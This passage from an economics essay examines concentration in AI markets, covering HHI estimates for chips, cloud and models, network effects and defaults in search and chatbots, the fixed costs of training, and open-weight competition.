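### AI models

Companies sell access to models through chatbot subscriptions, per-use charges for other businesses' software, and features in products such as office programs. Google and Meta do not report their model revenue separately, so outsiders cannot calculate a complete HHI by revenue.

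Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for inference, the business of running trained models for customers, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to a change from roughly two equal-sized firms to roughly five. Du's dataset includes 318 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account, along with a larger set of Epoch records. Chatbot subscriptions sold directly to the public do not pass through a marketplace, so these figures may be a poor guide to the consumer market, where one brand could have a much larger share.

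Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023 the shares were 12%, 50% and 7%. The estimates predate Anthropic's growth in 2026. Although Anthropic overtook OpenAI, the three firms' combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Their shares alone give an HHI of at least 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025.

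Market shares are hardest to calculate for consumer use. OpenAI serves about a billion people, according to Epoch, while Google reported more than 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app in October 2025. The figures are for different dates, and adding them would double-count the many people who use both. Time spent in each app would be a better measure, as it was in the Meta case.

Dividing 10,000 by an HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which makes the layers easier to compare.

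| Layer | What was counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, all designers (Voronoi) | Computing power shipped, late 2025 | Nvidia, 65.5% | 4,820 | 2.1 |
| Cloud (Haranas, from Synergy) | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | 1,360 | 7.4 |
| Ownership of computing power (Epoch AI) | Installed or delivered chips, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | at least 1,150 | at most 8.7 |
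| Models, inference (Du) | Sales of model use, early 2026 | not given | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Models, business use (Menlo Ventures) | Spending by companies, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | at least 2,770 | at most 3.6 |

### Turnover among model makers

The lead in AI models keeps changing hands, which is an obvious argument against calling the market a monopoly. Monopoly power has to last, and a company that can lose first place within two years has had little chance to exploit its lead.

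Anthropic is the best example of why the AI industry is not closed to challengers. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from the company's securities filing. On 19 November it went public in the largest initial share sale on record, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

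Studies of actual purchases also find that customers often change models. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed usage on OpenRouter around the release of new models. Customers took up new models quickly, and use of those models levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly drew customers from rivals, while others mainly brought in new demand. Many applications used several models at once, which should make it easier to switch between them.

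*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The leading models and developers changed often, and no model led in every type of task. Models that anyone can download were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability, yet they did not take over the market, so buyers evidently care about more than price and test scores. The study also estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand was just above one.

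An elasticity that low could mean a little market power or a great deal. If 1.1 were the elasticity facing a single developer, the profit-maximising Lerner index would be 0.91, and the price would be eleven times marginal cost. If it were the elasticity of the whole market, the identical-product model Syverson describes would give an average margin of only 19%, using Du's HHI of 2,086. Short-run estimates also miss customers who take months to switch. And a developer trying to win customers may charge much less than the price that would maximise its current profits, which would help explain why model prices have been falling so fast.

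Turnover is therefore good evidence that no model maker has had a secure monopoly so far, but weaker evidence that the market is competitive in the long run. In Menlo's figures, the lead passed between companies already among the leaders, and outsiders lost ground. Anthropic also grew while the whole market was growing very fast, so much of its new revenue may not have come from its rivals.

Its share price is also ambiguous evidence of market power. The company's $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors may expect the market to keep growing, but they would also need to expect good profits, which are hard to sustain in a market where customers can easily leave.

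### Dependence on chip and cloud suppliers

The other reply to the turnover argument is that competition between model makers may do little to weaken their suppliers. According to Epoch's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. If one developer overtakes the other, the money spent on renting hardware still goes to much the same few companies.

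*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to Fortune's account of the company's filing, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A fast-growing model company can thus have large sales and no operating profit, while Nvidia keeps a margin of about 75%.

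Dependence is strongest where a supplier is also a competitor. Google rents computing to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, and the big cloud companies own stakes in some of the developers they supply. When chips are scarce, Google has to divide them between its own lab and the rivals that rent from it. If Google began to favour its own lab, an HHI for models would not change unless the developers' market shares did.

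Chip and cloud suppliers also need the AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy from several clouds, and SpaceX has started renting capacity to Anthropic and even Google, so a developer that dislikes one provider's terms has some chance of finding another. OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from companies other than Nvidia. Anthropic buys enough chips to make a rival chip worth producing, which gives it bargaining power that a small application company lacks.

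Nvidia in turn depends on a few buyers. Its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. Tunguz counts $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's $107.6 billion as sales to hyperscalers that are building chips to replace Nvidia's. The remaining $47.5 billion came mainly from AI developers and "neoclouds", smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI. These customers make no competing chips, but many rely on Nvidia to help finance their purchases. Their share of its sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter as Nvidia tightened its terms, leaving it slightly more dependent on the hyperscalers.

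## Network effects, data and default settings on digital platforms

Unlike the companies that buy chips and cloud services, people who use a search engine or a social network rarely compare suppliers or bargain with them, and one firm often serves nearly all of them. Google, for example, handles about 90% of the world's web searches. The usual explanation is network effects: a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, so the largest one keeps growing until the market "tips" to a single firm. If network effects are enough to explain these monopolies, the monopolies would have formed under strong governments too, and the loss of regulatory power that Huws describes made little difference.

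### Direct, cross-side and data-driven effects

In a direct network effect, users of the same kind benefit from one another. The computer scientist Alan Dix gives an example in *The Abomination of AI*. Dix works on a Mac and thinks Apple's Keynote might be better for some effects, but largely uses PowerPoint because other people need to open the slides.

A cross-side effect links different groups of users. Weyl and White (2014), in *Let the Right "One" Win*, use the example of video games, where players want the console with the most games and developers want to write for the console with the most players. Some cross-side effects run in only one direction. Advertisers prefer a search engine with many users, but few people choose a search engine for its advertisements.

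In a data-driven effect, users' behaviour improves the product. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, describes this as a loop in which more customers supply more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more customers. The loop works only if what a firm learns from one customer helps it serve others. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, therefore separate learning across users from learning within users. A search engine learns across users when people's clicks reveal which page best answers a question, because it can then show that page to everyone. A thermostat that learns when its owner gets up improves only for that owner. This makes the owner reluctant to change thermostats but gives nobody else a reason to buy one. For this reason, Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications*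 (2021), an article on the same research, counts only learning across users as a network effect.

Network effects from data may also fade sooner than direct ones. Each new colleague who uses PowerPoint is another person to share slides with, but the millionth click on the same search result does almost nothing to improve the search engine.

### How a market tips

Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, survey the models that economists use to study competing platforms. In a simple one, platforms A and B stand at opposite ends of a line of length 1. Users occupy the line evenly, each standing closer to the platform they personally prefer. Everyone expects a share n of users to join A. A user at distance x from A gets a value of θn − tx from joining A and θ(1 − n) − t(1 − x) from joining B, where θ is the strength of the network effect and t is the strength of personal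 preference. The platforms are otherwise identical. Somewhere on the line stands a user for whom the two values are equal, and everyone closer to A than that user joins A. Setting the values equal gives A's share:

x = 1/2 + θ(2n − 1)/(2t)

Suppose θ = 2 and t = 1, and people expect 55% to join A. Under the formula, 60% will join. If people then expect 60%, the share rises to 70%, then 90%, then 130%, which means everyone joins. If θ is only 0.5, the share falls from 55% to 52.5%, then 51.25%, and drifts back to an even split. Each round multiplies A's distance from 50% by θ/t, so the market tips when the network effect is stronger than personal preference.

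The winner depends on what people expect at the start. If they had expected 45% to join A, B would have taken the whole market with the same product. Tipping can therefore leave a market with one dominant firm, whether or not that firm was better than its rivals.

Once everyone is on A, a slightly better rival attracts nobody. With θ = 2 and t = 1, B's advantage must be worth more than θ − t = 1 to win over even the users who most prefer it. If the advantage is 1.1, A's share falls to 95%, then 85%, 65%, 25% and zero. A platform protected by network effects can seem secure for years and then lose its users quickly.

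Weyl and White think that economists and officials have exaggerated the danger of lock-in, because a rival can attract users with subsidies as well as with a better product. It can pay early users enough to make up for its empty network, then reduce the payments as the network fills. Weyl and White cite Amazon and Uber as firms that subsidised their way to a large user base, and AltaVista and MySpace as apparently entrenched firms that declined. They also doubt that one dominant platform is always bad, since users gain from being in the same place, and would rather regulate the winner than prop up its competitors. Their argument requires the newcomer to have enough money to pay the subsidies and a good prospect of earning it back, and few newcomers to web search could meet those conditions.

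### What weakens tipping

The model assumes that everyone picks one platform, but many people use several, which economists call multihoming. Someone who has two messaging apps, A and B, can still reach a friend who moves from A to B. Varied tastes also make tipping less likely, because they raise t. Some people will pay for a console with fewer games if it has the ones they like.

Interoperability, the ability of competing products to work together, weakens the network effect. Dix points out that other programs can open PowerPoint files because the format is open. If a user of one platform gets a fraction k of the normal benefit from people on the other, the effective strength of the network effect falls from θ to θ(1 − k). With θ = 2 and t = 1, the market no longer tips once k exceeds one half. Big platforms have little reason to allow interoperability voluntarily. Caillaud (2016) notes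 in *Network effects and two-sided platforms* that larger and more efficient firms are more likely to resist compatibility because it shrinks their advantage.

This is a serious problem for the view that markets tip whatever the government does. A government that can make platforms interoperate can affect whether a market tips. A strong network effect and a weak regulator might then produce a monopoly that neither would have produced alone, and the strongest version of Huws's argument depends on this kind of interaction. The model cannot show how often this happens, and it has little bearing on markets where network effects are weak.

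### Why most people use Google

A search engine does not become more useful to someone because their friends use it, so direct network effects cannot explain Google's share of web search. The remaining possible explanations are data, default settings, habit and better results.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited American computer users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 people who stayed to the end, 96% had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

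One group had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% chose Bing. If people had been staying with Google because changing the setting was a bother, many more should have switched.

The researchers offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers kept Bing when the payments stopped. By then they had the same free choice as the first group, but they had used Bing for two weeks. In a later survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it, so the effect was probably due to both learning and habit.

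A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Among those who had kept it and answered the survey, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

The quality of the results mattered less than one might expect. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the links on each page. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by a statistically insignificant 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. People's preferences also differed widely. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%.

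Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate changes to the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Gain to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
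| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Everyone pays attention, knows both products and can switch freely | 75.8% | $5.92 |

On these estimates, inattention and ignorance of Bing account for about 13 points of Google's share. Removing them would cut the HHI from about 8,030 to 6,330, still more than three times the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Most people do prefer Google, but their preference may owe something to its long dominance, which has given it decades of revenue to spend on its product. The experiment shows why people choose Google now, but cannot show how Google got ahead.

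Defaults matter mainly because they stop people from trying alternatives. This helps explain why Google pays about $26 billion a year for default positions, even though few of its users would choose Bing if asked. Those payments are at the centre of a US competition case. Because people don't try alternatives, a choice screen alone also achieves little. When researchers asked Bing users to choose a search engine, 14% moved to Google, so requiring every browser to show a choice screen might even raise Google's share.

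Weyl and White's subsidy strategy works in the simulation, where Google's share would fall to 51.7% if Bing paid its users an extra $10 every two weeks. That would cost Microsoft $260 a year per user, and people could open several accounts to collect more. Microsoft already offers Bing users rewards worth up to $10 a month, and most people still use Google.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, which is a major limitation because changing the default could be harder on phones. Its participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general.

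### How quickly extra data stops helping

The simulated data-sharing rule fails because people respond little to better results and Google's data would not improve Bing's results very much. Allcott and colleagues estimated the second effect from Bing's records. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly the same small amount to the click rate. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The researchers call this analysis more speculative than the experiment because it relies on strong assumptions.

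Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) find a bigger role for data in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* In April 2020, they worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to run the same searches with the same algorithm on between 0.1% and 100% of its stored data. People who did not know which search engine had produced the results then rated them. For popular searches, the ratings stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

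The two findings can be reconciled if each doubling of data helps by a similar amount, because the gain from more data then depends on how far behind a search engine is. Bing, with about 11% of the American desktop market, could multiply its data by nine at most, or just over three doublings. A newcomer with 0.1% could multiply its data by a thousand, or about ten doublings. Data could therefore keep small newcomers out of the market without being the main reason why Bing trails Google.

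Data could also discourage newcomers from competing. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which user data make improvements cheaper. If a small firm invents something better, the dominant firm can copy it at lower cost and recover its lead. Investors foresee this and do not fund the small firm, so the dominant firm can also innovate less without losing its lead. Klein and colleagues think their results support the data-sharing duty in the EU's platform rules, although they describe sharing as necessary but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

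### Network effects in AI assistants

An AI assistant, like a search engine, works just as well for a person whose friends use a different one. A cross-side effect could develop if programmers built their tools around a single company's model, but many of the apps that Fradkin followed on OpenRouter use several. Developers can also switch models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), closed models, which customers cannot download, handled roughly 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled 23%. The two figures do not cover exactly the same companies, and OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare options. The newer figure still suggests that cheaper models have since won a large part of this market, which they had failed to take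 over in 2025.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024), an American think tank, argued that data-driven network effects were unlikely to matter much in AI. The history so far supports this, because Google had far more user data than OpenAI or Anthropic and could not stop either from growing. But search records may not be very useful for training a chatbot, while hundreds of millions of conversations could be, so the companies that now have them might gain an advantage that Google's older data did not provide.

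*The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts that assistants' memory of their users will create a "winner-take-all" market, because an assistant that knows its user well gets used more and so learns still more. This is mostly learning about each user separately, which could make people reluctant to leave without making the leading assistant any better for newcomers. Several companies could then each keep their own loyal customers. However, *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found, using records from Yahoo's search engine, that having more data about each person also sped up learning across people. Long personal histories might therefore strengthen a data-driven network effect, though nobody appears to have measured this for AI assistants.

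Two estimates of how many AI assistants people use seem to conflict. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of the people surveyed had used at least two in the past six months. *GenAI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026), which tracks mobile apps, found that 86% of American users regularly used only one. The survey recruited mainly through technology forums, and 80% of its respondents used AI daily, so it describes enthusiasts. Apptopia counted an app only if a person opened it at least five times in a month, and it did not count use on the web. Its figure is probably the better guide to ordinary phone users.

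The chatbot market has not tipped, even though most phone users stick to one app. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* gives ChatGPT 46.4% of global users at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. These three shares alone bring the HHI to about 3,030, so the market is highly concentrated. But ChatGPT's share fell below 50% only in March, whereas strong network effects should have increased its lead.

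Defaults could change this more than network effects do. Google plans to replace its older voice assistant with Gemini on Android phones during 2026, and in *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, PYMNTS expects Gemini's use to rise without people having to change their habits. The search experiment is a reason to take this seriously, but the evidence from trials of AI apps is more mixed. Apptopia compared the month before and the month after people installed a second chatbot, and in three of the four pairings they spent more time with the first one after installing the second. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5% less time with ChatGPT. Everyone in the comparison had sought out another assistant, so they may behave differently from people who find one already on their phone.

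Governments could make it easier for people to switch AI assistants. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that rights to move personal data, together with common technical standards, would reduce the lock-in that an assistant's memory creates. No measurements support this prediction, but moving a chat history should be easier than moving a social network, because the user's friends do not have to move too. Portability would do little for people who never try a second assistant. In search, Allcott and colleagues found that defaults matter most for people who never try an alternative.

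## The costs of building AI models and the advantage of size

Chatbots have only weak network effects, so if a few developers come to dominate AI models, it will probably be for another reason. Cost is the one most often suggested. A developer spends a great deal on a model before selling anything, and a developer with more customers can spread that spending over more sales. This could concentrate a market under even the most capable competition authority, since it is legal for a firm to have lower costs than its rivals.

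### Average cost and the number of firms

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however much it sells. Running the model for customers adds a smaller cost to each sale. With a fixed cost F, a running cost m per unit and q units sold,

average cost = F/q + m

Developers usually charge per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 million units of a million tokens each has an average cost of $11 per unit, while one that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $2. If the larger firm charges $5, it makes $3 per unit, while the smaller firm would lose $6 per unit at that price. Even if the model were free to run, the smaller firm would need to charge $10 per unit to recover its training cost.

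Several firms can still survive if competition is gentle enough for each to recover its fixed cost. Syverson's identical-product model, where a firm's margin is its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, ε, gives a rough number. If n equal firms share yearly sales of R, each sells R/n and keeps a fraction 1/(nε) of that after running costs, which comes to R/(n²ε). Firms enter as long as this covers a yearly fixed cost of F, so

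n = √(R/(εF))

With sales of $100 billion, an elasticity of 1 and a fixed cost of $4 billion, the market has room for five firms, and the HHI is 2,000. If the fixed cost rises to $25 billion, the market has room for two firms, and the HHI is 5,000. But if sales grow as fast as the fixed cost, the number of firms stays the same.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra argue that rising training costs push AI towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, while growing demand makes room for more firms. They could not tell whether costs or demand would grow faster.

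### What models cost now

Korinek and Vipra cite Epoch AI's estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that the cost of training leading models was doubling or tripling each year. At those rates, training a leading model in 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion. These figures cover only the final training run, not trial runs or salaries.

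Running costs can also be well above $1. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for every million tokens its GPT-4o model generated, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. With a fixed cost of $3.5 billion and a running cost of $10, the average cost is $45 a unit for the smaller firm and $13.50 for the larger one. The smaller firm's average cost is now 3.3 times the larger firm's, compared with 5.5 times in the first example, because both firms pay the running cost on every unit. If running costs fall and training costs don't, the advantage of size grows again.

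Company accounts show the total cost of being a leading developer but do not separate fixed costs from running costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 results, which the press reported from audited accounts. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's own projection for 2025, which excludes depreciation. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* gives Anthropic's latest figures.

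| Developer and period | Revenue | Costs | Cost per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $2.16 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $0.91 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $1.03 |

Anthropic's costs per dollar of revenue fell by more than half as it grew, which is consistent with economies of scale. OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but still spent more per dollar of revenue, so size is not the only influence.

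Anthropic's costs per dollar of revenue then rose in the third quarter, even though its sales grew by 47%. About $2 billion of the increase in costs came from matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that and share-based pay, its operating margin still fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times computing and infrastructure costs to 1.72 times. The running cost per unit, m, is constant in the simple formula, but it can rise with output when a firm is growing fast and chips are scarce.

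A smaller rival would struggle to match Anthropic's research. If half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter went to research and training, that would be 29 cents per dollar of revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend $2.90 per dollar of revenue to do the same amount.

The largest fixed costs are in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre typically costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner writes off the investment over five years, operating expenses are only about a tenth of the yearly cost, so an idle data centre costs almost as much as a busy one. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, still too little to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI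 projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would leave even these companies unable to pay for their data centres entirely out of current income.

Renting lets a developer avoid the construction bill, so an entrant needs less capital than the data centre figures suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of outside money to reach quarterly sales of $17 billion. A newcomer would now need more, since Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million for all of 2023 and has since grown about fourfold a year. Revenue at this one very successful company grew faster than that in the latest year, rising twelvefold.

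### Korinek and Vipra's argument about scale, scarcity and integration

Korinek and Vipra argue that AI developers benefit from economies of scope as well as economies of scale. A single general-purpose model can check computer code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can recover the training cost from many industries. A specialist that trains its own model for hospitals must recover the whole cost from hospitals. Adapting a general-purpose model to each use, known as fine-tuning, adds a much smaller fixed cost.

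Chips and training data are also scarce. Researchers have found that a model's performance improves predictably with the computing used to train it. These relationships, called scaling laws, make bigger training runs a less risky investment and so encourage firms to compete for the same chips. High-quality public text is running out, and many websites now block the programs that collect it, including 79% of American news sites that blocked OpenAI's by 2024. Early developers faced fewer restrictions on collecting text than newcomers do. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes more computing, so it helps firms that are short of data only if they have plenty of chips.

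Experienced researchers are also scarce because they take years to train. They prefer to work where they will have enough computing power and good colleagues, so a new laboratory usually has to pay extra to attract them. This gives frontier developers an advantage in hiring people who can get better results from the same computing power.

Developers and their suppliers also have an incentive to merge, because each adds its own markup. Suppose a service costs nothing to run and sells 10 − p units at a price of $p. A firm that owned both the chips and the model would charge $5, sell 5 units and earn $25. If the two businesses were separate, the chip company would charge the developer $5 a unit, the developer would charge customers $7.50, and they would sell only 2.5 units and earn $18.75 between them. A merger would raise the firms' profits and reduce the customers' price. Nvidia charges four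 times what its chips cost to make, a markup that Google partly avoids by designing its own.

Vertical integration has benefits, so competition authorities cannot simply oppose it. Korinek and Vipra accept these benefits but warn that an integrated firm could refuse rivals the chips, data or customers they need, or offer them worse terms. They also worry about exclusive contracts and minority investments, which can give a large company influence over a developer without a takeover.

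Korinek and Vipra warn of monopoly but do not claim that it had already arrived. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI, then Elon Musk's AI company, had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early 2000s, when digital platforms lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

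No such shake-out has left one developer dominant. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported the leading scores in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under Arena's formula, a model that leads by D points wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons, so Anthropic's would beat OpenAI's only 53% of the time. Votes on everyday answers may miss differences that matter in difficult work, but they suggest that ordinary users had several close substitutes.

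### Their policy conclusions

Korinek and Vipra recommend a remedy for each cause. Governments could build public datasets and sometimes require firms to share data, although this may conflict with privacy law. Common technical standards would make it easier for businesses to switch models, and services that sell access to several models for one fee would encourage people to try more than one. Authorities should have stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because undoing a merger does not take back trade secrets the firms have already shared. If models become as essential as electricity, developers should have to serve similar customers on similar terms. AI services should also face the same liability and licensing rules as the people they compete with.

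Some of these goals conflict with safety, as Korinek and Vipra recognise. Competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety, and a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous if anyone can download it. They think governments might eventually have to accept less competition to keep people safe.

Most of these remedies need considerable regulatory capacity. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of an earlier version of the study, emphasises the danger of regulatory capture, in which powerful developers shape the rules to suit themselves. In that case, economies of scale create large firms, which then weaken regulation, much as merged companies did in Huws's account of the 1970s. Even if costs are the original cause of monopoly power, stronger regulators could stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent.

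### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leading developer might also gain an advantage that no platform had, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". A laboratory with the best model can use it to write code and test ideas, so it sooner builds the next model, which is an even better research tool. Its lead could keep growing, as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly.

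Whether the lead grows depends on how fast others copy. Suppose that each year the feedback adds a fraction s to the lead and copying removes a fraction c:

next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + s − c)

If s is 0.2 and c is 0.5, a lead of 12 months shrinks to 8.4 months after one year and 5.9 after two. If s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, the lead grows to 15.6 months after one year and 20.3 after two. Secrecy reduces c by slowing copying. AI laboratories published their methods fairly freely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have shared much less since. A developer that kept its best model for its own staff would slow copying further and could also raise s.

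Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest making leading firms share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. This would be hard to enforce because a regulator would need to know which internal results matter, and sharing them could spread dangerous methods.

Developers take the feedback seriously. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the core of the company's business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An Epoch AI article from October 2026 asked whether AI could automate AI research yet and answered "Not yet". But a model can give its owner an advantage long before it replaces the researchers. The close scores on Arena suggest that copying had at least kept pace with any feedback until early 2026, though they cover only released models.

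### Why matching gets cheaper while leading gets dearer

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Epoch took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

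Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first firm to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology remove it. At the initial rate, a price of $1 would drop to about 12 cents within six months, so a leader has little time to profit from any one advance.

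These figures are prices, which can fall because costs fall or because firms accept smaller margins. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, a fivefold fall without any technical progress. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. These cuts are good evidence of competition, but some might not last if weaker firms left the market.

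Staying in the lead still gets more expensive because developers use the savings to build more capable systems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, but much of the progress at the top depended on models that cost more to run. Training is similar. Better methods and chips make it cheaper to match older models, and followers already know that the goal is achievable, while the leader pays for the experiments that fail.

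Suppose the leading firm spends $1 billion on training this year and triples its spending every year, while the cost of training a model to any fixed standard falls by 80% each year.

| Year | Cost of leading | Cost of matching the year-0 model | Cost of matching last year's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| 1 | $3 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $40 million | $600 million |
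| 3 | $27 billion | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

Old capabilities soon become cheap enough for almost any firm. Staying exactly one year behind the leader costs a fifteenth of what the leader spends, but that cost triples every year, so small firms would eventually be unable to afford even that. The likely result is many sellers of older capabilities, fewer close followers and very few leaders.

The leaders' power depends on what customers need. A firm that sorts emails can use last year's model, so a leader cannot charge it much, but a firm that designs drugs might pay a large premium for a slightly better one. If older models come to satisfy most demand, the leaders will have fewer customers to pay for the next training run, and its cost could limit how far they get ahead.

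### Open-weight models and distillation

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Any cloud company can then offer the model without paying to train it, at a price little above the running cost. This limits what others can charge for similar performance.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less, while Stanford HAI reported that the gap for open-weight models in general reopened that year after nearly closing. Chinese companies now release many of the strongest open models. According to Fortune (2026), the food-delivery company Meituan built a model, LongCat-2.0, that matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from about five months earlier, and said it had used only Chinese-made chips. Meituan is an unlikely entrant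 to an industry with such high fixed costs, but it had another business to pay for them.

Open models depend on sponsors, which weakens them as a source of competition. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Such a company can stop releasing open models whenever its strategy changes. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese firms may hold down the American firms' prices without earning enough to overtake them.

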